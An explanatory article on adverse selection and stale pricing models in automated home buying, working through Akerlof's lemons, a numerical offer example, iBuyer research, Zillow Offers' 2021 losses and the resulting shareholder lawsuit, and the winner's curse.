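# Adverse Selection Against Automated Buyers and AI Agents With Out-of-Date Models

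## How an automated offer loses money when the other side knows more

Adverse selection is the tendency of an offer to attract mostly the people for whom it is too generous, because they know something that the offerer does not. In health insurance, for example, the people keenest to buy a policy at a given premium are often those who expect to claim on it. Insurance textbooks used the phrase before economists did, and economists have since found the same pattern in markets for used cars, loans and houses. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, notes that the newer term "hidden information" describes the cause, while "adverse selection" describes the consequence.

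Software that makes offers is badly exposed to adverse selection. One example is an iBuyer, a company that makes quick cash offers for homes and resells the ones it buys. Its program estimates what a house is worth, deducts something, and sends the owner a price. That price is a standing offer, which the company must honour until it updates or withdraws it. The owner is the counterparty (the person, firm or agent on the other side of a deal), and has often lived in the house for years. Buying quickly widens the gap between what the owner knows and what the company knows. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, argue that a fast purchase means a less accurate valuation, and Zhang, Lu and Gui, in *iBuyer vs Agent*, add that a company without time for a thorough inspection relies on what the seller reports.

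An automated buyer can also lose money because its model is out of date. If the model was built on last spring's sales and conditions have changed since, it is stale, and its offers will drift too high or too low even if it was accurate when it was built. Staleness and adverse selection make each other worse, because sellers are more likely to accept the offers that have become too high than those that have become too low.

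### Why acceptance is evidence

Suppose ten houses look identical from outside, but five are worth $280,000 and five are worth $320,000, and only the owners know which are which. A buyer values each house at $300,000, which is right on average, and offers $290,000 for each, expecting to make $10,000 a house. The owners of the five cheaper houses accept and the other five refuse. The buyer loses $10,000 on every house it buys, because each is worth only $280,000.

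The valuation had no bias. The buyer went wrong by pricing on the average value of all the houses, when the only houses that matter to the accounts are the ones whose owners say yes. The expected profit on a completed deal is

expected value, given that the seller accepts, minus the price paid,

and the first term is usually lower than the plain average, because a seller who knows the value is readier to accept when the value is low. The same revision happens on the other side of the market. Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026), in *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, describe a seller who names a price to a better informed buyer: if the buyer accepts, the seller has reason to think that the item was worth more than it had seemed. A careful offerer makes that revision before naming the price, since it is foreseeable.

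Acceptance should lower the buyer's estimate of what the purchase is worth, but the buyer can still profit if it offered far enough below its original estimate. *Toward a Broader Conception of Adverse Selection* was first published as "Conditional on Getting to Trade, Your Trade Wasn't All That Great". Heicklen changed the title because readers wrongly took it to mean that trade could not benefit both sides.

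The margin a buyer needs is hard to work out because the expected value of a house whose owner accepts depends on the offer price. A buyer who lowers the offer pays less for each house but also changes which owners accept.

### Akerlof's used cars

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the American economist George Akerlof uses used cars to show what can happen when sellers know more than buyers. People who have owned a car for a while know whether it is a good one or a "lemon", American slang for a bad one. Buyers cannot tell, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them, and most of the cars on sale are lemons.

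The result can be worse when there are many grades of quality. In Akerlof's numerical example, cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. At a price of 2, all the owners are willing to sell, but the average quality is 1, so the average car is worth 1.5 to a buyer, who will not pay 2 for it. If the price drops to 1.5, the owners of cars better than 1.5 withdraw, average quality falls to 0.75, and the average car is worth only 1.125 to a buyer. Each further cut drives out the best of the remaining cars. At any price *p* in this range, the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which is worth three quarters of *p* to a buyer, so no cars are sold. If buyers valued a car at more than twice what it was worth to its owner, the market would work, because the average car on offer would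 be worth more to them than its price.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a version with only two qualities of car, in which the market only partly collapses. Suppose half the cars are lemons worth $4,000 to a buyer and half are good cars worth $10,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,000. An owner who values a good car at $8,000 therefore keeps it, even though an informed buyer would have paid more than that. The lemons still sell, at a price that reflects their quality.

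Real used-car markets survive adverse selection, and Danish records give a rough measure of how much sellers lose to it. In *Durables and lemons*, Blundell, Gu and colleagues (2026) linked the register of every car in Denmark from 1992 to 2009 to the owners' incomes and wealth. They estimate that someone who sells a car after one year loses 12% of its original price because dealers cannot distinguish it from a lemon, on top of 19% in ordinary depreciation. After two years the penalty is 6%, and it keeps shrinking. Nobody can observe hidden quality directly, so these figures come from fitting an economic model to how long people keep their cars. A rival version in which everyone knows each car's quality predicts far more trading down after a loss of income than Danish households did, which supports the model. The earlier evidence they review is mixed. Adams, Hosken and Newberry found no adverse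 selection among Chevrolet Corvettes auctioned on eBay, while Emons and Sheldon found support for it in Swiss sales.

The Danish market survives largely because some people who lose income and need cash sell good cars. Their cars raise the average quality that dealers see, and the estimated penalty is smaller when household incomes are more uncertain and more people have to sell.

Durvasula and Roughgarden show that under fairly broad conditions the two sides still realise a fixed fraction of the possible gains from trade, even in the worst equilibrium (a state in which neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone). The exception is rare, very bad private news. In their example, the seller learns only whether an item's quality falls below some low threshold. Buyers take any willingness to sell as a sign that it does, so sellers without the bad news cannot get an acceptable price,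 and only the few poor items trade. As the threshold falls, the gains from trade shrink with its square. The same example has other equilibria in which trade goes well, so this outcome is possible but not certain. For a buyer of houses, it suggests that a rare and expensive defect, such as failing foundations, may harm the market more than ordinary variation in the state of the kitchens.

### An offer on a house, worked through

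A buyer estimates that a house is worth *m*. The true value is *m* + *u*. Only the seller knows *u*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −$30,000 and +$30,000. Selling quickly, without viewings and delays, is worth $10,000 to the seller. The seller therefore accepts whenever the offer plus $10,000 is at least the true value.

These numbers are invented but reasonable for an American home. Tomasz Piskorski, writing for Columbia Business School, finds from transaction records that many sellers accept about 3% less on average to avoid the usual sales process, and $10,000 is 3% of the price of a $333,000 house. The buyer in the example misses by more than $15,000, or about 4.5% of that price, half the time. Zillow, the American property-listings company, reported in July 2025 that its automated valuation had a median error of 7.01% for homes not on the market and 1.83% for homes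 on the market, where the listing supplies fresh information. The example buyer's median error falls between those two figures.

Suppose the buyer offers $5,000 less than the estimate. The seller accepts if the house is worth no more than *m* + $5,000, that is, if *u* is at most +$5,000. That covers $35,000 of the $60,000 range, so 58% of sellers accept. Among them, *u* ranges from −$30,000 to +$5,000 and averages −$12,500. The buyer pays *m* − $5,000 for houses worth *m* − $12,500 on average and so loses $7,500 a deal, whereas a buyer who priced on the average house would have expected to make $5,000.

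If the buyer offers $20,000 less than its estimate, only the 33% of sellers with *u* at or below −$10,000 accept. Their houses are worth *m* − $20,000 on average, which is exactly what the buyer pays. So $20,000 is the break-even discount, the amount below its own estimate that a buyer must bid to make neither a profit nor a loss on the average accepted deal.

The discount rose by $15,000 between those two cases, but the result improved by only $7,500 a deal. Each extra $1,000 of discount saves the buyer $1,000 on price but lowers the average value of the houses it buys by $500. This happens because the sellers with the best houses drop out, which is the mechanism Akerlof described, although this market has not collapsed.

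The break-even discount here is $20,000, which is the most that a house can fall short of the estimate ($30,000) minus what a quick sale is worth to the seller ($10,000). If sellers were in no hurry, the buyer would need a discount of $30,000, and practically nobody would sell at that price. If a quick sale were worth $30,000 to them, the buyer could pay the full estimate and every seller would accept, so there would be no adverse selection. Sellers' other reasons for selling protect the buyer, as they do Danish car dealers. Better valuation also helps, since halving the range of *u* to $15,000 either way lowers the break-even discount to $5,000.

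The result also depends heavily on the assumption that every seller knows *u*. Suppose some sellers know as little as the buyer. They accept the $5,000 discount because they expect the house to be worth *m* and value the quick sale at $10,000, and the buyer makes an average of $5,000 on each of them. The $5,000 discount is then profitable overall as long as no more than about 53% of sellers know what their house is worth. An automated buyer can therefore do well for some time with badly informed sellers, then start losing money when better informed ones find it, even if its software hasn't changed.

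### When the market moves and the offer stays put

So far the buyer's estimates have been right on average. Now suppose every house in the area loses $10,000 in value, and the sellers know this but the buyer's model still reflects the old prices. The discount stays at $20,000.

The true value is now *m* − $10,000 + *u*, and the seller accepts if *u* is at or below zero. The acceptance rate, the share of the buyer's offers that counterparties accept, rises from 33% to 50%. The buyer pays *m* − $20,000 for houses worth *m* − $25,000 on average, so it loses an average of $5,000 per deal. If the market had risen by $10,000 instead, only the 17% of sellers with *u* at or below −$20,000 would accept. Their houses would be worth *m* − $15,000 on average, and the buyer would gain an average of $5,000 per deal.

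| Discount | Unseen market move | Share accepting | Average value of accepted houses | Profit per deal | Profit per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | none | 58% | *m* − $12,500 | −$7,500 | −$4,375 |
| $20,000 | none | 33% | *m* − $20,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $20,000 | −$10,000 | 50% | *m* − $25,000 | −$5,000 | −$2,500 |
| $20,000 | +$10,000 | 17% | *m* − $15,000 | +$5,000 | +$833 |
| $30,000 | none | 17% | *m* − $25,000 | +$5,000 | +$833 |

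The gain and the loss per deal are the same size, but the buyer makes three times as many purchases in the fallen market. Out of 600 offers, half in each market, the buyer completes 150 purchases after a fall and loses $750,000 on them, and completes 50 after a rise and gains $250,000. The net loss is $500,000, or about $830 per offer. The buyer loses money even though the model's errors average zero across all 600 offers, because more sellers accept when its offers are too high.

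If the same third of sellers had accepted in both markets, the errors would have cancelled, with $10,000 lost on each house after a fall and $10,000 gained on each after a rise. The loss comes entirely from how acceptance responds to the error. In this example, with the discount at $20,000 and a market move of *x* thousand dollars, the expected profit per offer is (20*x* − *x*²)/120 thousand dollars. The first term averages to zero when rises and falls balance, but the squared term reduces profit whichever way the market moves. Doubling the size of the unseen moves therefore quadruples the average loss, to about $3,300 an offer for moves of $20,000 up or down.

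A bigger discount helps only a little. If the market doesn't move, the buyer earns the most per offer, $833, at a discount of $30,000. If the market moves $10,000 up or down without the buyer seeing it, the same discount earns nothing, because nobody accepts after a rise and the buyer only breaks even after a fall. These unseen moves raise the break-even discount from $20,000 to $30,000, so the buyer has to price as though the market had already fallen. Deeper discounts earn a small profit, all of it from the few people who still sell after a fall.

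Some owners do time their sales using private knowledge of their neighbourhood. In *Testing for Information Asymmetries in Real Estate Markets*, Kurlat and Stroebel (2014) studied about 1.5 million property sales over nearly twenty years in Los Angeles County. When estate professionals' share of the sellers in a neighbourhood was one standard deviation above average, prices there went on to grow 0.13 percentage points a year more slowly. Houses that estate agents bought for themselves gained almost a full percentage point more than others, which is hard to explain if everyone was equally well informed. The effect on prices is small, though. On a $333,000 house, 0.13% is about $430 a year, far less than the $10,000 in the example. A gap that large more likely comes from ordinary news, such as a rise in mortgage rates or a run of weak sales, that owners have heard and an old model does not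 yet reflect.

The Full Stack Economics essay *How Zillow's homebuying scheme lost $881 million* uses fantasy football to show how outdated information and adverse selection combine. In fantasy football, participants take turns choosing real players for their teams. The essay's author missed the draft, so the website chose for him from its staff's ranking, which might be updated only a few times a week. His team consisted almost entirely of players the ranking overrated, including some who had recently been injured. The other participants had seen the news and passed those players over. The ranking was sensible on the whole, but it produced a terrible team because other participants took the players it underrated. According to the essay, the same thing happened with Zillow's home purchases after the company raised its bids just as the market softened. Auctions have a related hazard, the winner's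 curse, in which a bidder wins because its estimate was the most over-optimistic.

Machine-learning researchers would describe an out-of-date model as a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the cases it now handles. Standard methods assume no such difference, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists ordinary situations where one arises, such as when a medical model is moved to another hospital or a vision system is used with a new camera in a new climate. Shift is hard to notice in time because, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, the true outcomes of recent cases are typically not yet known. An automated house buyer learns what a house was worth when it resells it, perhaps months later, and may have bought several hundred more by then.

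Adverse selection causes a distribution shift even when the market has not moved. In the example with the $20,000 discount, the model's average error is zero across all the houses it values, but it overvalues the houses the buyer ends up owning by an average of $20,000. Testing the model on a representative sample of all the houses it values would not reveal this problem.

### Hidden information, staleness and bad luck

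Suppose the buyer pays $313,000 for a house and resells it for $300,000. The accounts record a $13,000 loss whatever the reason. There are at least three possible reasons, which differ in who knew what when the seller accepted.

The seller may have had hidden information, such as knowledge of a fault that the buyer's data did not include. Amit Seru, a Stanford finance professor interviewed in *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021), says pricing algorithms tend to miss things a visitor would notice, such as local noise and neighbours who neglect their lawns. His account follows Akerlof's, in which an offer at the average price puts off owners of good houses and appeals to owners of bad ones. The buyer could not have learned about the particular fault without an inspection, but it could have known that sellers generally know such things and based its offer on what a house is likely to be worth if the seller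 accepts. The buyer can therefore predict its total losses from hidden information without being able to predict which purchases will lose money.

An automated buyer may also offer too much because the market fell before the offer went out and its model had not caught up. This is staleness. The buyer could have known about the fall, since recent sales and interest rates are public, and the remedy is fresher data or an offer that expires sooner. At the moment of the deal, however, a public fact that the buyer has missed has the same effect as one that only the seller knows. The two problems can also overlap for a single house. Zillow warns that public records can lag behind what owners and agents know. If an extension or a fire has not yet reached the county's files, the seller knows something the buyer doesn't, and the buyer's data is also out of date.

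The remaining possibility is that neither side knew. For example, a large local employer might announce a month after the purchase that it is closing, causing prices to drop. The buyer's loss is then bad luck, and the seller's acceptance gave no warning of it. If both sides had been equally ignorant of *u* in the worked example, every seller would have accepted the $5,000 discount, and the buyer would have made an average of $5,000 a house, with individual results ranging from a $25,000 loss to a $35,000 gain. Seru says such errors "wash out" across a portfolio of standard, easily valued homes. That is true of errors specific to each house, but a market-wide fall after the purchases affects every house in stock at once, so owning more houses doesn't help. The buyer could have known only that such falls happen and how much money it would take to survive one.

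Mistaking one cause of losses for another is expensive. If hidden faults are causing the losses but the buyer blames an out-of-date model, it will refit the model on newer sales and keep losing money, because the newer records also omit the faults. If the model is out of date but the buyer blames bad luck, it will wait for the losses to pass while sellers accept more and more of its overpriced offers. If the buyer has only been unlucky but thinks sellers are taking advantage of it, it will increase its discount and drive away the owners of the best houses first.

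## Automated home buying and the losses at Zillow Offers

Zillow ran a home-buying business, Zillow Offers, from 2018 to 2021 and closed it after losses. Hidden information, an out-of-date model or bad luck could each explain those losses. The company's accounts, a study of how iBuyers trade in ordinary years and a long lawsuit help narrow down the cause.

An owner starts a sale to an iBuyer by asking for an offer online. Zillow began with the Zestimate, its automated estimate of a home's current value, and sent a pricing expert to adjust it. Other software then forecast how long the home would take to resell and how its value would change in the meantime, and Zillow set its offer accordingly. If the owner accepted, Zillow bought the home, made some repairs and listed it on the open market. This account comes from shareholders who later sued the company, as the U.S. District Court for the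 Western District of Washington summarised it in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022).

An offer of this kind depends on a valuation of the house and a forecast of prices. The valuation can be wrong because of hidden information, while an unexpected turn in the market throws off the forecast for every house in the area. Zillow carried the risk of a bad forecast from the day it agreed a price until the day it resold the house.

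An iBuyer earns the difference between its purchase and resale prices, plus a fee from the seller. It uses this income to pay for repairs, staff, loans, property tax and the cost of selling.

### What iBuyers earned from 2013 to 2018

Buchak and colleagues measured iBuyers' trading in five places where they were active: Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, near Atlanta. The July 2022 version of their paper uses deeds and listings from 2013 to 2018 and covers Opendoor, Offerpad, Knock, Zillow and Redfin. These companies often bought through subsidiaries with names like "OD Arizona D LLC", which the researchers had to trace. They found about 6,000 iBuyer purchases among nearly a million transactions. In Phoenix, the iBuyers' share of sales rose from about 1% in 2015 to about 6% in 2018.

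On average, iBuyers resold a house for about 5% more than they paid. Most of this gross spread came from buying cheaply. They paid 3.6% less than other buyers did for similar homes in the same zip code and quarter, or about $9,000 on an average house. They also resold homes for 1.6% more than other sellers got, or about $4,000, partly because they set higher asking prices and waited.

The discount at which iBuyers bought houses looks more like the price of a fast sale than a sign that the houses were worse. The average listed home took 91 days to sell, and the iBuyers' sellers mostly skipped listing. If hidden faults explained the discount, they should have lowered the resale price too, but iBuyers resold at a premium. They don't seem to have fixed any faults first, since their listings mentioned renovation less often than those of ordinary sellers. On top of the discount, sellers paid iBuyers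 fees of 6.5% to 7.5%, somewhat higher than the usual estate agents' fees of 6% or less.

iBuyers' annualised gross return was about 6.6 percentage points higher than that of other owners who bought similar houses at the same time. About 5 points of this came from the spread and only about 1.5 from movements in the market. iBuyers operated as dealers, typically holding a house for about 100 days, and their business didn't depend on a housing boom.

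Automated buying needed houses that software could value. Buchak and colleagues found that recorded facts such as size and age, together with the zip code and quarter, were alone enough to explain over 80% of the variation in iBuyers' prices but 68% in everyone else's. Other buyers' prices evidently reflected things that the records leave out, such as a view or a neglected house next door.

The researchers then tested whether iBuyers avoided houses where such things mattered most. They fitted a pricing formula to sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers existed, to find which kinds of house it priced badly, such as those on large plots. From 2013 to 2018, iBuyers bought nothing in the hardest-to-price quarter of houses, even in cities where they were active. Each 10-point increase in the expected pricing error lowered the chance of an iBuyer purchase by 0.79 percentage points, which is more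 than the average purchase rate of about 0.6%. iBuyers earned their lowest returns on the hard-to-price houses they did buy.

iBuyers also avoided houses that were slow to sell, although the owners of those houses have the most to gain from an instant offer. They stayed away from houses with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months. They mostly bought fairly new homes on modest plots for $100,000 to $250,000.

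### The trade-off between speed and accuracy

These patterns suggest that iBuyers feared adverse selection, but they don't show how much it cost. To estimate the cost, Buchak and colleagues built a search model, a simulated housing market in which buyers and sellers take time to find each other.

In the model, owners are content with their homes until something, such as a new job, makes them want to move. Half of the movers are in a hurry. Nobody can own two homes at once, so a mover must sell before buying. One way is to list the house and wait for a buyer, who inspects it thoroughly and makes the seller pay for any fault. The other is to sell to the iBuyer, which closes in 15 days but relies on a quick check that sorts houses imperfectly into "good" and "bad". The iBuyer picks the offer *p* that maximises

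the average of (chance that the seller accepts *p*) × (value to the iBuyer − *p* − cost of hidden repairs),

where the average covers sound and faulty houses and both kinds of seller. Owners of faulty houses accept more readily, since the alternative is to list and pay for the repair. The formula therefore gives faulty houses more weight than their numbers warrant. Two things stop the market from collapsing as Akerlof's did: some owners need to move quickly, and some simply like the convenience.

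The researchers chose model settings that reproduced the 2018 data, then changed one feature at a time. The resulting iBuyer shares of all sales were as follows.

| Simulated iBuyer | Share of sales |
|---|---|
| As in 2018 | about 5% |
| Takes 90 days to close | 0% |
| Takes 10 days longer to close, with the same accuracy | below 1% |
| Closes quickly but misjudges a quarter of houses | below 2% |
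| Cannot tell good houses from bad at all | just above 1% |
| Rents each house out until it sells | about 14% |

An iBuyer that takes ten days longer loses most of its business, because nearly all its customers are in a hurry. One that cannot judge houses loses almost as much, because it has to offer less to cover the faulty houses it buys by mistake, and the lower price puts off owners of sound ones. In the model, a buyer has to be both quick and accurate to attract sellers and still make money, which may explain why hardly any companies bought and resold homes on this scale before iBuyers.

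The 14% in the last row reflects the cost of leaving a house empty, which has nothing to do with information. The iBuyer loses the value of having someone live there, and a leaking roof can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. In a slow market the house stays empty for longer, so the iBuyer must bid lower, which again puts off owners of sound houses.

When the researchers simulated a fast market, in which an ordinary listing sells in about 30 days, the iBuyer's share fell almost to zero. Roughly 80% of the houses it bought after judging them good were faulty, because the owner of a sound house has little reason to accept a discount to save two weeks.

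That 80% is a share of very few purchases, because nearly every owner of a sound house must have turned the iBuyer down. Under the simulation's 2018 settings, 10.9% of houses have a hidden fault, and the iBuyer's check misjudges only 0.3% of houses. Out of 100,000 houses, the check would pass about 89,000 sound ones and 33 faulty ones. If all 33 owners of faulty houses accepted the iBuyer's offer, faulty houses would make up 80% of purchases only if about eight of the 89,000 owners of sound houses accepted too.

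The faults are also small, with hidden repairs costing an estimated $1,490 each. Buchak and colleagues interpret this as a sign that iBuyers catch serious problems or protect themselves from them by contract. Even when 80% of purchases are faulty, the average cost is about $1,200 per house bought. That still matters in the model because the iBuyer's margins are thin.

The researchers also tested the model on data they had not used to build it, and the result is less reassuring than they suggest. They compared its predictions with actual changes in prices and selling times when iBuyers entered a market. The model predicts that prices rise 0.8% when iBuyers take 4.88% of sales. The paper gives the ratio of these as 1.6, close to the 1.4 it measures in real data, but 0.8 divided by 4.88 is 0.16. Unless one of the figures is a misprint, the predicted effect is about a ninth of the measured one.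 The model also predicts an increase of 0.14% in the chance of selling within two weeks, whereas the measured increase was 1.57%. It predicts the direction of both changes correctly, so its account of who sells to iBuyers and why is more trustworthy than its exact percentages.

A later version of the paper, which the *Journal of Political Economy* accepted, keeps the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Buchak and colleagues no longer give the 5% spread in their abstract, which says only that the spread is positive. Piskorski, a co-author, now puts the sellers' average discount at 3% instead of 3.6%. In his summary for Columbia Business School, he adds that a valuation error of just above 5% of a home's value is enough to make an iBuyer's market share collapse. Zillow's published median error for unlisted homes is higher, at 7.01%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since iBuyers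 choose homes that are easier to value than most, but they suggest why it matters so much that iBuyers are selective.

### Zillow Offers from launch to closure

Zillow entered this business in April 2018, a few years after Opendoor and Offerpad. Until then, it had earned most of its money from advertising and referral fees. When Zillow's co-founder Richard Barton returned as chief executive in February 2019, he set a target of buying and selling 5,000 homes a month, which the company hoped to reach by 2024.

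In May 2020 Barton attributed the improvement in Zillow's buying and pricing to "the machines getting smarter". In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate itself as an initial offer in some markets. According to the shareholders, this took the pricing expert out of the process. Experts are slow and expensive, but they might notice what the records leave out.

On November 2, 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce. The results it published that day report figures for its Homes segment, which consisted almost entirely of Zillow Offers.

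| Period | Zillow Offers revenue | Homes segment loss before tax | Loss as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2020 | $1,223 million | $178 million | 15% |
| July–September 2020 | $186 million | $76 million | 41% |
| January–June 2021 | $1,473 million | $118 million | 8% |
| July–September 2021 | $1,173 million | $422 million | 36% |

The business lost money in each of these periods. Revenue collapsed in the summer of 2020 because most iBuyers had stopped buying homes early in the pandemic, but it later recovered. In the first half of 2021, the loss shrank to 8% of revenue.

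The next quarter's loss included a write-down of about $304 million, a reduction in the recorded value of the company's homes. Zillow said it had bought homes during the quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. Without the write-down, it would still have lost about $118 million, as much as in the previous six months combined.

Zillow expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the last quarter of the year, mainly on homes it had not yet bought but had already agreed to buy at prices it now considered too high. A buyer that discovers its model is wrong can stop making offers the same day, but it will keep buying homes already under contract for weeks.

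Estimates of the total loss vary with the period they cover. Piskorski gives nearly $900 million, and Full Stack Economics $881 million. Those figures fit 2021 alone better than the whole life of the business. The losses in the table add up to $793 million, and the expected losses for the last quarter of 2021 bring the sum to more than $1 billion, not counting 2018, 2019 and the end of 2020.

### Why Zillow paid too much

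Barton's explanation was that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated", and that a bigger business would make Zillow's profits too volatile. There is good evidence that the forecasts missed in both directions. At an investor conference in September 2021, Zillow's chief operating officer, Jeremy Wacksman, said that the company aimed to keep its result on each home within 2% of break-even. In the second quarter it had made about 5.76%. Wacksman said much of that came from rising house prices, so Zillow had underestimated the market in spring before overestimating it in summer.

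But the forecasting problem doesn't explain why Zillow owned so many homes when its estimates were too high. Buchak and colleagues point out that prices were rising in most markets during 2021, so owning houses should have made money. An iBuyer could lose that much only by paying more than the homes were worth or by counting on even faster growth.

Buchak and colleagues see adverse selection as a factor in Zillow's losses. In June 2021, homes typically found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67% of American metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. These conditions resemble the fast market they simulated, where sellers gain little from a quick offer and those who still accept one are mostly owners whose homes the iBuyer has overvalued. They conclude that iBuyers should have bought fewer homes that year, and decline to guess why Zillow bought more.

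The argument is a good reason for Zillow to have shrunk, but hidden faults as small as those in the model cannot account for its losses. At about $1,200 a house, Zillow would have needed to buy around 250,000 homes to lose $304 million. It was trying to sell about 7,000 when Zillow Offers closed. Hidden faults may have cost more per house in 2021 than in 2018, particularly if Zillow had become less choosy, but they would have had to cost many times more to explain the losses. Overpaying for sound houses is a simpler explanation, and shareholders offered a reason for it in their lawsuit.

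According to the shareholders, Zillow was missing its purchase targets in early 2021 because its software underestimated how fast prices were rising, so its offers were too low and too few owners accepted. On June 15 Zillow announced that it had upgraded the Zestimate to react faster to the market. The shareholders say that it also began a programme called Project Ketchup, which added "overlays" to push offers well above what its algorithm and pricing analysts had recommended. They allege that this raised offers by an average of 400 to 800 basis points between about the start of June and August, and led Zillow to "significantly overpay for thousands of homes". Their allegations rely heavily on accounts from former employees.

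On a $250,000 house, an increase of 400 to 800 basis points is $10,000 to $20,000. The iBuyers that Buchak and colleagues studied paid about $9,000 less than other buyers for an average house, so that increase would have cancelled their discount and perhaps far exceeded it.

The higher offers may not have looked reckless at the time, however. Subtracting 400 to 800 basis points from the 576 that Zillow made per home in the second quarter gives a result between a gain of 176 and a loss of 224, almost exactly the range Wacksman said the company was aiming for. If prices had kept rising as they did in spring, the higher offers could have met the purchase target and roughly broken even. Because much of the spring profit came from rising prices, slower growth was enough to turn the same offers into losses. Zillow may also have corrected the same error twice, once in the upgraded algorithm and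 again by hand.

On this account, Zillow's trouble began with an out-of-date model. While its estimates lagged behind a rising market, Zillow bought few homes and made a good profit on each, like the house buyer in the earlier example who didn't know prices had risen. Zillow then raised its estimates too far and bought so many overpriced homes that its losses exceeded its earlier profits.

Offers this generous would have changed who accepted them. The simulated iBuyer in a fast market bids at a discount, so it loses the owners of sound houses. An iBuyer that bids above the market price attracts owners of all kinds, so it may overpay for ordinary houses. If the shareholders are right, the simulation doesn't describe Zillow in the summer of 2021. Adverse selection would still have operated between neighbourhoods and types of house, since owners would have accepted most often where the overpayment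 was largest.

A jump in acceptances can be a warning sign for an automated buyer, but it is easy to mistake for success. On August 5, 2021, Zillow's executives attributed the growth in its inventory of homes to consumer demand. The shareholders called that misleading because they believed the raised offers had caused the growth.

A shortage of renovation workers made matters worse. Zillow said its third-quarter Homes revenue was $1.2 billion, instead of the expected $1.45 billion or so, mainly because it had limited capacity to renovate and resell homes. The shareholders blame Zillow for the shortage, saying it tried to recover what it had overpaid by cutting renovation budgets and asking contractors to do more work for less money, until contractors began refusing jobs.

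Either way, homes took longer to resell, which made the original forecast less reliable. iBuyers' thin margins leave little room for forecast errors. Piskorski worked through an example for The Real Deal, a property trade publication, in which an iBuyer buys at a 3.6% discount and resells at a 1% premium. In that example, a 5% fall in house prices would erase both.

Zillow's statements show that it overpaid for homes in the third quarter of 2021, was committed to overpaying for more in the fourth, and couldn't renovate and resell them fast enough, but they don't show why it overpaid. The shareholders' explanation best fits the size and timing of the losses, but no court has decided whether it is true.

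### What the lawsuit settled

Zillow's shares fell 32% over two days in November 2021. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group*, shareholders who had bought since August alleged that executives had praised the company's algorithms and cost savings while hiding that it had raised its offers and cut back on renovations. Because the case was about whether Zillow had misled investors, the courts did not need to determine what had gone wrong with its pricing.

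In December 2022 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington let most of the case proceed. At that stage a judge must treat a complaint's factual claims as true and ask only whether they would make a plausible case. The order's account of Project Ketchup therefore records the shareholders' allegations rather than findings by the court. The court dismissed the claims about Wacksman's statement that some improvements would last, because the statement was a prediction.

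The later rulings concerned whether the shareholders could sue as a group. The district court ruled in August 2024 that they could, and an appeals court agreed in September 2025. In June 2026 Zillow asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) repeats that the company closed Zillow Offers because it could not predict house prices accurately enough. The petition says the shareholders' complaint is about manual adjustments that Zillow made to its pricing algorithms "to improve their accuracy", whereas the shareholders had described the adjustments as meant to buy more houses. If the software was underestimating prices in spring, raising its offers could have both made them more accurate and helped Zillow buy more houses.

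The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2026. On October 28 Zillow agreed to settle for $212.5 million in cash, as Stempel (2026) reported in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*. Insurance will cover about $48 million of it. Zillow admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement still needed a judge's approval when the company announced it. The settlement means there will probably be no trial to test the former employees' accounts against Zillow's internal records.

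### Rivals and Opendoor

Other iBuyers faced the same fast market and uncertain prices in 2021, but Buchak and colleagues note that they appear to have cut their purchases late that year while Zillow kept expanding. The evidence is thin, since the researchers mention it only briefly and cite a newspaper report. If this is right, it counts against the idea that nobody could have seen the danger. The rivals could cut back without a better forecast of house prices, provided they noticed that their forecasts had become less reliable and had no volume target that stopped them from buying less.

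Redfin was cautious in 2021 but still closed its home-buying programme, RedfinNow, in 2022. The whole company lost nearly 30% of its revenue that year.

Opendoor, the largest iBuyer in the 2013–2018 data, stayed in business, but according to Piskorski's figures for Columbia Business School, it has persistently lost money, generally between 5% and 15% of revenue. An iBuyer's revenue comes mostly from reselling houses, so that would be a loss of roughly $17,000 to $50,000 on a $333,000 house after all costs. These losses are much larger than the hidden repairs in the search model, but they do not measure adverse selection because they include overheads and interest as well as pricing mistakes. Piskorski says that such companies may still be in a growth phase and that Amazon also took a long time to become profitable.

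Zillow hoped that better pricing software would help its home-buying business. In 2021 it described the Zestimate offer as proof of its advances in machine learning and AI, about eight months before it announced that it was closing the business. Buchak and colleagues expect that better algorithms and new data could let iBuyers price many more kinds of house. They doubt that this alone would make iBuyers much bigger, because an accurately priced house still stands empty until somebody buys it. In the 2018 data, iBuyers found buyers no faster than ordinary sellers did, even though Zillow and Redfin own some of the most visited property websites. The researchers estimate that even with perfect technology, iBuyers would handle no more than 20% of home sales.

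## The winner's curse in auctions and in choosing among deals

An iBuyer can overpay for a house even if the owner has no information that the company lacks. Suppose the owner asks four companies for offers and takes the highest. The winner is usually a company that overvalued the house, so it can lose money even though its valuations are right on average. This is the winner's curse, and it affects anyone who competes using an uncertain estimate, including lenders pursuing the same borrower.

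### Oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico

The term "winner's curse" comes from the oil industry. In the early 1960s the American company Atlantic Refining won almost every drilling lease it bid for at a sale in the Gulf of Mexico, which strained its budget for a couple of years. Ed Capen, then a geophysicist at the company, told AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, that Atlantic overcorrected at the next sale. The geologists, the geophysicists and the research department each marked down the bids without knowing the others were doing the same, and the company bought nothing.

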